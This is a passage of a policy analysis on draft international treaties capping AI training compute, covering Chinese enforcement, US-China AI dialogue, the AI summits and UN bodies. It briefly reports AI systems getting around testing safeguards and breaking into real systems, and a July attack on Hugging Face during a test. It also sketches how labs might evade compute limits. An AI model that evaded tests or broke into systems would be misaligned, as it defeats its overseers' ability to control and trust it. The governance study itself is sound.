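*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", who could halt a training run, revoke a licence permanently, dismiss a team, prosecute individuals or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. The critic argues that China has no such regulators, because central ministries, local governments and favoured companies can all put pressure on the regulators there. In the critic's scenario, the regulator would follow the treaty at first, then make small concessions, such as overlooking an underreported training run or a test in which a developer hid what its model could do. Eventually a company might approach superintelligence while the regulator either knew nothing or was complicit.

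The critic cites failed attempts to regulate the electricity industry independently in the early 2000s, and a 2025 report that found Chinese enforcement of AI rules "selective and uneven" because it comes in campaigns that follow Party priorities. But another of the critic's examples suggests that officials with no legal independence can stop even one of the country's most powerful companies. In November 2020 the authorities halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Still, foreign governments could not be sure that officials would do the same for a treaty limit once Party leaders had other priorities.

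The critic would therefore ask for competence, transparency and outside supervision instead of independence. Centralised power might even help, because if Party leaders wanted the limits enforced, they could act through the Party committees already inside Chinese technology companies, and it would be clear who had the final say.

### Provinces and laboratories

Local governments would do much of the daily enforcement, and China rewards local leaders for growth, investment and prestige. The critic imagines provincial officials helping a prized AI company shape its safety assessments and delay inspections. Something similar happened under the air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, when officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The critic suggests that a treaty body could monitor local officials tactfully by offering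 them equipment and training.

Pollution came from a very large number of sites, whereas few sites could train a frontier model. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for training at 10^25 FLOP and ban it at 10^27. At half speed, 1,000 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach the first threshold and more than 60 years to reach the second. Provincial officials could therefore help a company evade licensing much more easily than they could help it break the ban. The MIRI agreement's limits are much lower, so they would be easier to evade this way.

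The critic also expects laboratories to exploit loopholes. A company might train several models below the threshold, partly on smuggled chips, pass a basic audit and then merge them into a more capable one. Merging separately trained models usually gives a much weaker result than a single run with the same total compute, so this is less dangerous than better methods of spreading one run across several sites. The critic thinks evasion is more likely in China because companies there have weaker internal oversight. The retailer Pinduoduo, for example, released apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. But Volkswagen had a supervisory board and compliance staff when its engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, so no treaty should rely on self-monitoring in any country.

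The technical remedies the critic cites are proposals for chips that periodically record a model's weights and for methods of checking a developer's account of a training run against those records. Chinese chipmakers and data centre operators would have to cooperate.

### The civil nuclear model

The critic proposes repairing the plan by modeling it on China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work with two Chinese bodies, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Both belong to Party-led ministries, yet the critic describes the industry as a success by most accounts.

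China's acceptance of IAEA inspectors is a weaker precedent than it looks. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China accepts inspections only under a voluntary agreement that took effect in 1989. It chooses which sites to offer, and the IAEA inspects only a few of them. A compute agreement on these terms would let China decide which data centres inspectors could see, and China would presumably leave out the military ones.

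AI companies also have more incentive to break the rules than nuclear operators do. A nuclear operator that neglects safety risks an accident at its own plant, so it wants much the same thing as the safety regulator, whereas an AI company that secretly exceeds a training limit gets a better model. China also has only a few nuclear operators, all large state enterprises, while many of its leading AI companies are private and compete fiercely.

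The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match, because China has no special status under it. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times since the convention took effect in 1997. This shows that China will admit foreign inspectors to commercial sites when the same rules apply to everyone. But China has never faced a demand to inspect a site it had not declared.

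China's leaders could probably deal with weak regulators, uncooperative provinces and dishonest companies if they wanted a limit to hold, as they eventually did with air pollution. But domestic institutions could not make the leaders themselves comply, so the critic's fourth danger, that the national government might stop complying, is the most important.

### Whether the side that is behind wants a deal

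*AI 2040: Plan A* predicts that China would want a deal because it would otherwise fall behind and lose its power to whoever controlled the most advanced AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes this. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and notes that China leads in electric cars, batteries, power generation, industrial robots and older types of chip. It argues that a rising and confident China would need a strong reason to accept "one of the most invasive deals in world history".

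The Plan A argument works only if the American lead lasts, the lead is large enough to decide the contest, and China's leaders recognise this in time. The essayist is unsure of all three. If each had a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all three would be about 22%.

One of Plan A's authors conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The author added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, and the essayist accepted this. But by the same reasoning the leading country has less reason to sign, so a deal would be most likely when neither country was confident of winning.

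China is clearly behind on compute. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who organises meetings between governments and AI companies, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, without giving a source. The American and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's 2025 figures for where AI supercomputers are located, but Epoch AI's sample covered only about 10% to 20% of the world total. The table compares these shares with those in Plan A's story.

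| Share of AI compute | United States | China | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's 2025 sample | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Plan A's story, just before the deal | 80% | 8% | 10 |
| Plan A's story, 2040 | 35% | 20% | 1.75 |

Plan A would greatly improve China's relative position, which gives Beijing a better reason to sign than the threat of defeat does. The MIRI agreement offers China less, because the United States would keep its advantage in running existing models. If the Executive Council also limited chip production, the United States could keep that advantage for as long as the agreement lasted. The agreement's ban on research into more efficient AI chips would restrict an industry that China is developing to escape American export controls.

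China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that the weaker side does not always want limits. In 2020 the United States pressed China to join its nuclear arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, who then led the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, replied that China would gladly join if the Americans came down to its level. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. A training limit would meet Fu's condition, because it would bring both countries down to the same number. Chip limits that preserved the existing ratio between the two countries would not. Inspections would also show the United States how far behind China was.

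The critic of *A Narrow Path* thinks China's interest in complying will fade as it learns to make its own advanced chips, because it will then have less to lose from sanctions. The critic expects shifting national interests to be the greatest obstacle to an ambitious treaty, and argues that the United States already has little to lose by leaving. So the critic wants the treaty to offer access to markets and advanced chips from the start, along with a share of the benefits if anyone builds safe and profitable human-level AI. *A Narrow Path* addresses defection by states only in its second stage, after the limits have taken effect.

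American policy is moving away from such incentives. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). American officials could offer to lift export controls in return for a cap, but each new control also gives Chinese companies more reason to replace the American chips they would regain access to.

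China might also want a cap out of fear of losing control of AI, whichever country was ahead. Lonergan (2026) observes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing considers the dangers of AI to the Party's rule as well as to international security. The Chinese government has worked hard to control information, so it has an obvious reason to fear a system it cannot control. But the same concern could lead it to tighten control over Chinese companies without signing a treaty.

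### What Chinese officials have proposed

Chinese officials often call for human control of AI, but none of China's main international proposals appears to include a limit on training. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for risk assessments, safety testing and cooperation on emergencies. It also calls for faster construction of data centres and other computing infrastructure. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation to coordinate development and governance and help poorer countries gain access to AI. The organisation could one day host talks about limits, but China did not propose it for that purpose.

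In July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. This may be the closest a Chinese official has come to endorsing a halt, but Zhang was describing the ability to stop a dangerous system and did not propose stopping development in advance.

Chinese statements about military AI focus on accidents and miscalculation. Lonergan quotes a 2021 position paper in which China warned that AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and upset the global balance. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which Fu Cong used to lead, now covers AI, while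 in Washington several agencies share the subject. If the two governments negotiated a cap, China would already have an office with arms control experience to handle the talks.

Two other Chinese positions would make those negotiations harder. In its latest five-year plan, as Lonergan quotes it, the government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". China also argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Most of the drafts would control chips through the few companies that make them, nearly all of which are in the United States or allied countries. Chinese officials could easily see this as an extension of the export controls they already oppose. Letting China help run the system, as the MIRI agreement does through the Executive Council, might partly answer that objection.

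### Chinese scholars on a pause

No Chinese scholar appears to have published a review of any of the treaty drafts, but some have discussed a pause. In a report of 4 June 2026, Anthropic suggested that leading laboratories in several countries could slow down or pause together if each could verify that the others had done so. Yao Xu and four colleagues at a Fudan University research centre responded sceptically in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the longest of these discussions.

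Their commercial objection is that Anthropic published the report three days after filing confidentially to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, and that the data it gave as evidence of danger also advertised its technical lead. Their political objection is that the company helps American intelligence agencies while asking the rest of the world to slow down, and that its two restrictions on military use, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect people in the United States.

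These reasons to distrust Anthropic are weak arguments against a treaty that would also bind American companies. Yao and colleagues also argue that a company's initiative cannot succeed without government enforcement, which a treaty would provide.

Their other objections would also apply to a treaty. They write that developers could train AI covertly in private data centres, that the technology might advance several generations while governments negotiated, and that no agreement could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. They overstate the last point, because very few of those groups could afford a run of 10^27 FLOP. It is a more serious objection to the MIRI agreement, which bans research and sets a limit that many more of those groups could reach.

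Yao and colleagues' objection that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities" is their hardest to answer. States have accepted such restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons, though usually after they had seen what the weapons could do. Yao and colleagues end with an example that explains some of their distrust. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company withdrew them from all customers. A Chinese reader would see this as the US government halting the use of a powerful model to keep it from foreigners.

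Other Chinese experts are more sympathetic to limits. In October 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The statement did not propose a compute limit. Xiao argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that China and the United States need to discuss how to prevent existential risks and keep AI under human control, and that competition can coexist with cooperation on selected subjects. Her centre at Tsinghua has held talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019.

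### The "nuclear-style safeguards"

In September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, two participants in those talks published recommendations for preventing accidental war. Brookings published them as *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) and describes the piece as an American and a Chinese perspective rather than a joint plan. Reuters reported them under a headline about "nuclear-style safeguards", which could easily mislead, because in nuclear policy "safeguards" usually means IAEA inspections. In the Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, neither participant asks for data centre inspections or a limit on compute.

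Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He would also protect energy, finance and health care, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. He wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed either proposal.

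China might not answer the hotline promptly, and the same delay would affect a treaty. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States. She expects nobody in the Chinese system would reply in a crisis until the top leaders had agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer". China could therefore miss the MIRI agreement's five-day deadline for answering an inquiry even if it were complying with the agreement.

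### The dialogue since September

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI, but not limits on it. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Shortly before Xi's visit in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

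Lonergan compares the statements that followed the September summit. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the Chinese statement, which used the term AI, the two sides "can continue their dialogue", prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump's officials use it for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not indicate that the talks are about the systems the treaty drafters fear.

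The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Lonergan writes that the new arrangements are not arms control because they do not slow AI development or include any verification or enforcement. She calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstanding each other. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had suggested that the two countries go further by defining what kind of threat would require them to slow frontier AI and setting a date to compare how each used testing and restrictions to control the pace.

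On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi's position as being that AI should remain under human control, and did not limit this to military uses. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts.

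Read literally, the Chinese wording would rule out a superintelligence that people could not control, and the treaty drafters want to rule that out too. Neither government has explained how it would know in advance that a system was uncontrollable, or what it would then forbid. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On the same day Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules. It is unclear whether officials have held the separate exchange that Washington promised by November.

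The two governments have agreed to set up a channel between officials, one of the early steps in MIRI's November 2025 paper. Sisson's and Jiang's proposals resemble another early step, a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two countries have not agreed to notify each other of large training runs, which MIRI would have them do before negotiating limits.

Miailhe argues that such talks can lead to binding rules quickly, as they did for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but governments agreed on binding cuts to harmful chemicals in Montreal two years later. By then, scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer, and manufacturers expected to sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up. American and Chinese officials do not yet have comparable evidence about superintelligence, and companies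 that gave up large training runs would have nothing equivalent to sell.

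## Influence on AI summits and the United Nations

Since 2023 governments have discussed AI safety at four international summits and in several UN bodies, so the drafts may have influenced official texts even though no state has adopted one. The strongest evidence of influence would be an official text that cites a draft. Weaker evidence would be a text that contains one of the drafts' distinctive provisions, which are a limit on training compute, a duty to declare chips, and an international body able to enforce such rules. The weakest would be officials debating a limit or a halt on the public record, as the House of Lords did in January 2026.

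A missing citation proves little about a treaty draft's influence, because diplomats seldom credit outside authors. In their statement, participants in the 2025 Paris summit acknowledged earlier work by the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and other official bodies, but no papers by academics or campaigners.

### The summit declarations

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union on 1 November 2023, at the first AI summit, in England. Miotti published his treaty the same month, too late to influence the negotiators. In the declaration, the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The closest they came to a limit was calling on developers to ensure safety through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures", a phrase that a government could interpret in almost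 any way. The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation* described the summit's subject, frontier AI, as shorthand for the largest models, but the declaration defines it by what models can do and does not mention training compute.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to a limit, but through a promise by companies. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become "intolerable", and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risks below those thresholds. Because "develop" includes training, this amounts to a conditional promise to halt training.

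Unlike the treaty drafts, the companies' summit commitments let each company set its own thresholds and judge whether it has reached them, and nobody can punish a company that carries on after reaching one. The companies listed a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards and the setting in which the model is used as possible ways to define a threshold, but not training compute. A company would therefore have to forecast a model's dangers before training it, which MIRI's drafters think nobody can do reliably. At the same summit, eleven governments agreed that their new AI testing agencies would share information and research.

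The Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from the subject of limits on AI. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025) lists priorities such as access to AI, jobs and energy use, and the nearest it comes to a limit is the aim that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". It mentions compute as something a new platform for public-interest AI would help to provide, along with data, talent and money. Capping the largest training runs could be compatible with expanding compute in poor countries, since those runs are on a far larger scale than a university's cluster in Nairobi, though the MIRI agreement's 16-chip rule could still affect the university.

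In *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott notes that the summit statement contains nothing concrete about AI risks and does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. He quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who accused the Paris signatories of ignoring the Bletchley consensus on the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed the summit's declaration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain did not. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that July that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance". The government also thought the text failed to "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain had signed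 other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Britain's complaint about the Paris text is not evidence that it would have accepted a compute cap, even though a treaty with numerical limits and inspectors would provide practical clarity. Twycross was explaining why Britain had rejected a vague text and did not ask for a strict one. In the same letter, she promised that future British legislation would encourage innovation and minimise the burden on business. The government later rejected a ban on superintelligence.

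India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. No drafter appears to have claimed influence on its declaration, and no training limit from it has come up in debate about the drafts. This is weaker evidence about the drafts' influence than the declaration's wording would be.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, in September 2024. They promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The compact contains no limit on training and treats computing power mainly as something developing countries need more of.

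The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025. It asked the panel's 40 experts for assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and confined their work to non-military AI. The panel could therefore report that large training runs are dangerous, but recommending a cap would exceed its mandate. Both treaty texts also cover military AI, which the panel may not examine. The panel's most direct contribution so far is a brief on AI agents, published in September 2026 as the General Assembly opened. The brief covers the Hugging Face attack, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

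The Global Dialogue opened in September 2025, a day after a Security Council debate on AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that delegates discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI and left its military uses to the Council. Governments can state their views at the forum, but it has no power to set rules.

An earlier UN group had considered a stronger option, an enforcing body like the one in the drafts, but postponed it. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 39-member advisory group in 2023, with members from governments, companies and universities, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. In its final report, in September 2024, the group decided not to recommend an international AI agency for the time being, but said governments might need an institution able to verify and enforce rules if the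 risks became more serious and more concentrated.

### The brief that cites the 2023 treaty

One document from within the UN system cites the 2023 draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief published in June 2025 by the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, lists the treaty in a footnote to a sentence about the dangers of an AI arms race, such as weaker international norms and strategic instability between major powers. The brief does not mention the treaty's proposed compute cap.

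In the brief, the board also thanks Aaron Scher for taking part in an expert roundtable, but the brief does not record what he said there. Scher and colleagues published the MIRI agreement five months after the brief, so the board could not have cited it. The board thanks three other participants, Mauricio Baker, Ben Harack and Robert Trager, whose verification research later informed the debate about the agreement.

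The board's main proposal resembles the drafts' monitored thresholds. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its government or an international body. The compute provider would check for this notification before granting access. Governments could extend this into a licensing system that denies uncertified developers large amounts of compute. The board credits the idea to researchers at the University of Oxford.

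The example threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. It is ten times the licensing level in *A Narrow Path* and 100,000 times the lower threshold in the 2023 treaty. A developer could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 without telling anyone. Above the threshold, the developer would have to give notice but could still go ahead. The arrangement also depends on the supplier being independent of the developer, but some of the largest developers own their data centres and would be checking themselves. The board acknowledges that developers could also rent computing power in a country outside the system.

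The board also lists the total number of AI chips in use among what an agreement could verify, which is close to the chip declarations in the 2023 treaty. It suggests neutral data centres, built and guarded jointly by rival states, for the most sensitive work. Experts disagreed widely about devices built into the chips. The most optimistic thought they could reach production at scale with two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought this impossible. The brief carries a disclaimer that it gives the scientists' own views and does not necessarily reflect the UN's position. No member state has to respond to it.

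### The call led by Finland and Norway

Governments issued their strongest joint statement on 21 September 2026, shortly before world leaders spoke at the General Assembly. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway organised *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Stubb's office published (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The statement has 22 signatures, including two from Finland and von der Leyen's, and some press reports mistakenly counted 22 countries.

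They warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, and wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, which would include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
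3. UN member states should "explore" a new international body that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request comes closest to setting a limit, since it would have governments meet if a model crossed a threshold. The signatories do not define the thresholds, and by writing "explore" they commit only to considering the institution. The table compares their text with the MIRI agreement.

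| Element | MIRI agreement | September 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^24 FLOP, which a developer can calculate before a run | Undefined "capability thresholds" |
| Consequence | Nobody may carry out the run | States meet |
| Chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents move to monitored sites | Not mentioned |
| International body | Technical body and Executive Council | An institution to "explore" |
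| Violations | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Not mentioned |

The signatories ask companies to put the "mandatory" tests into their own protocols, but do not promise to pass laws requiring them. Testing before release would also have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test.

According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview the two leaders gave to Politico, the document does not ask anyone to stop or slow research. Stubb said he personally preferred an institution like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 under Britain's presidency would take up the work, since those groups are smaller and more focused.

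The United States and China did not sign. Together they have about 90% of the world's AI computing power, if the shares in Epoch AI's 2025 sample still hold. India stayed out as well, and Britain, France, Italy and Poland were absent at the launch. Two signatories, the Netherlands and Germany, matter more to a compute cap than their AI industries suggest, because the chip-machine maker ASML is Dutch and Zeiss, which supplies its mirrors, is German. Their governments could restrict the supply of the machines, but they did not offer to do so in the call.

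Some of the support was tentative, including Canada's. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that Prime Minister Mark Carney had discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. Asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to planned domestic rules on chatbots and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. The proposed name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board recommends standards to financial regulators but cannot force countries to follow them.

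Some commentators wanted the UN to go further. In The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an Indian adviser on defence and technology policy proposed that developers give advance notice of large training runs, and that independent evaluators test every model above an agreed compute threshold before release. He wrote that these rules would not halt research. As a warning, he cited the UN's work on cyberattacks, where government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 norms of responsible behaviour, which are still voluntary. If a cap took eleven years to agree and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could by then match a run of 10^24 FLOP with less than 10^19 FLOP.

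### The Security Council briefing

Two days after the call, at a meeting convened by France, the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel. The Council had held debates on AI since July 2023, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

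None of the four appears to have asked for a limit on training compute. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He wanted international standards for measuring abilities and risks, and rapid reporting of incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. The verification systems would also be useful under a compute cap.

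Bengio wanted both a common definition of AI incidents and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that he told the Council "the dangers are real and imminent". According to the same article, Delangue said his company fought off the July attack with help from a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools refused more requests. His example is an argument against heavy restrictions on what models may do, but a weaker one against a compute cap, because most of the drafts would let defenders keep their existing models.

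The governments differed on how closely to cooperate. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, Xinhua, 2026) reports that French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said AI should not outpace people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. That principle could justify a slowdown, though he asked only for common rules and a global system of governance. In *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (FCDO, 2026), British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband called for rigorous testing, more openness from companies and stronger defences, and described a single set of global principles and standards as the eventual aim. Fu Cong, now China's UN ambassador, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders.

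Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, came closest to discussing the drafters' goal, and he rejected it. He said that the rapid progress of frontier AI was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The deputy ambassador of Russia, which like the United States has a veto in the Security Council, wanted each country to decide on its own controls.

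Those vetoes matter because the Security Council, unlike a treaty, can impose duties on every UN member. It did so in 2004, when it required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A Council resolution could in principle extend a compute cap to countries that had refused to sign a treaty. All five permanent members would have to support it or abstain, so the United States and Russia would both have to drop their opposition.

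### The Paris call of November

France had not signed the Finnish call at its launch, but President Emmanuel Macron issued his own declaration on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build ways to interrupt them. Governments and companies would publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format, strengthen their warnings about serious incidents and study a dedicated system for international cooperation. Governments also planned confidential channels for whistleblowers, which MIRI's drafters want too.

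The developers' promise in Paris to be able to interrupt their models is the closest match to the drafts, several of which include emergency shutdowns. Under the drafts, however, a public authority could order the shutdown of a data centre or a training run, while the developers promised only to be able to stop their own systems.

The signatories included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* adds Japan to the endorsers. It quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, who supports the whole text but expects it to fail because no regulator will follow up. The American and Chinese governments did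 not sign, nor did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting.

### Resemblance and influence

The table classifies each text by the strongest evidence of influence it contains. A text marked "Discussing" mentions a limit, a halt or an enforcing body in general terms, without any link to a draft.

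| Text or meeting | Nearest approach to a limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Testing and "other appropriate measures" | Silent |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Companies would not develop models with "intolerable" risks | Discussing a halt, without a compute limit |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | A scientific panel and a dialogue | Silent |
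| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Silent |
| Verification brief, June 2025 | Notice of runs, for example above 10^26 FLOP | Citing the 2023 treaty, but not for its cap |
| Mandates of the UN panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Assessments and debate | Silent |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None on record | No link to a draft known |
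| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | States meet when a model crosses a capability threshold | Discussing an institution and thresholds |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | The United States rejects a pause | Discussing a halt |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Developers can interrupt their own models | Silent |

No summit or UN text adopts a distinctive provision of the drafts. Some contain milder versions, such as notice of training runs or an international institution, but this does not show influence, because the ideas are older than the drafts. OpenAI's leaders proposed something like the IAEA for superintelligence in May 2023. Guterres said in June that he would support an AI agency of that kind, and in July he told the Security Council that he welcomed such calls. Miotti published his draft treaty in November and took much of its structure from the same arms control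 agreements. Stubb could have come to prefer an IAEA-like body without reading any of the drafts.

An official text that repeated an arbitrary figure from a draft would be better evidence of influence than one that proposed an inspectorate, which many people could think of independently. If a text required monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, or capped post-training at 10^23 FLOP, the figure would almost certainly have come from MIRI.

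Drafters can also influence officials without getting their proposals into a text. Miotti, Malo Bourgon (MIRI's chief executive) and Otto Barten (co-author of *How to Catch a GPU*) all signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as individuals. The appeal, launched during the General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. It leaves the choice of red lines to governments, so a state could support it without accepting a limit on compute. By the end of November 2026, governments had announced no such agreement.
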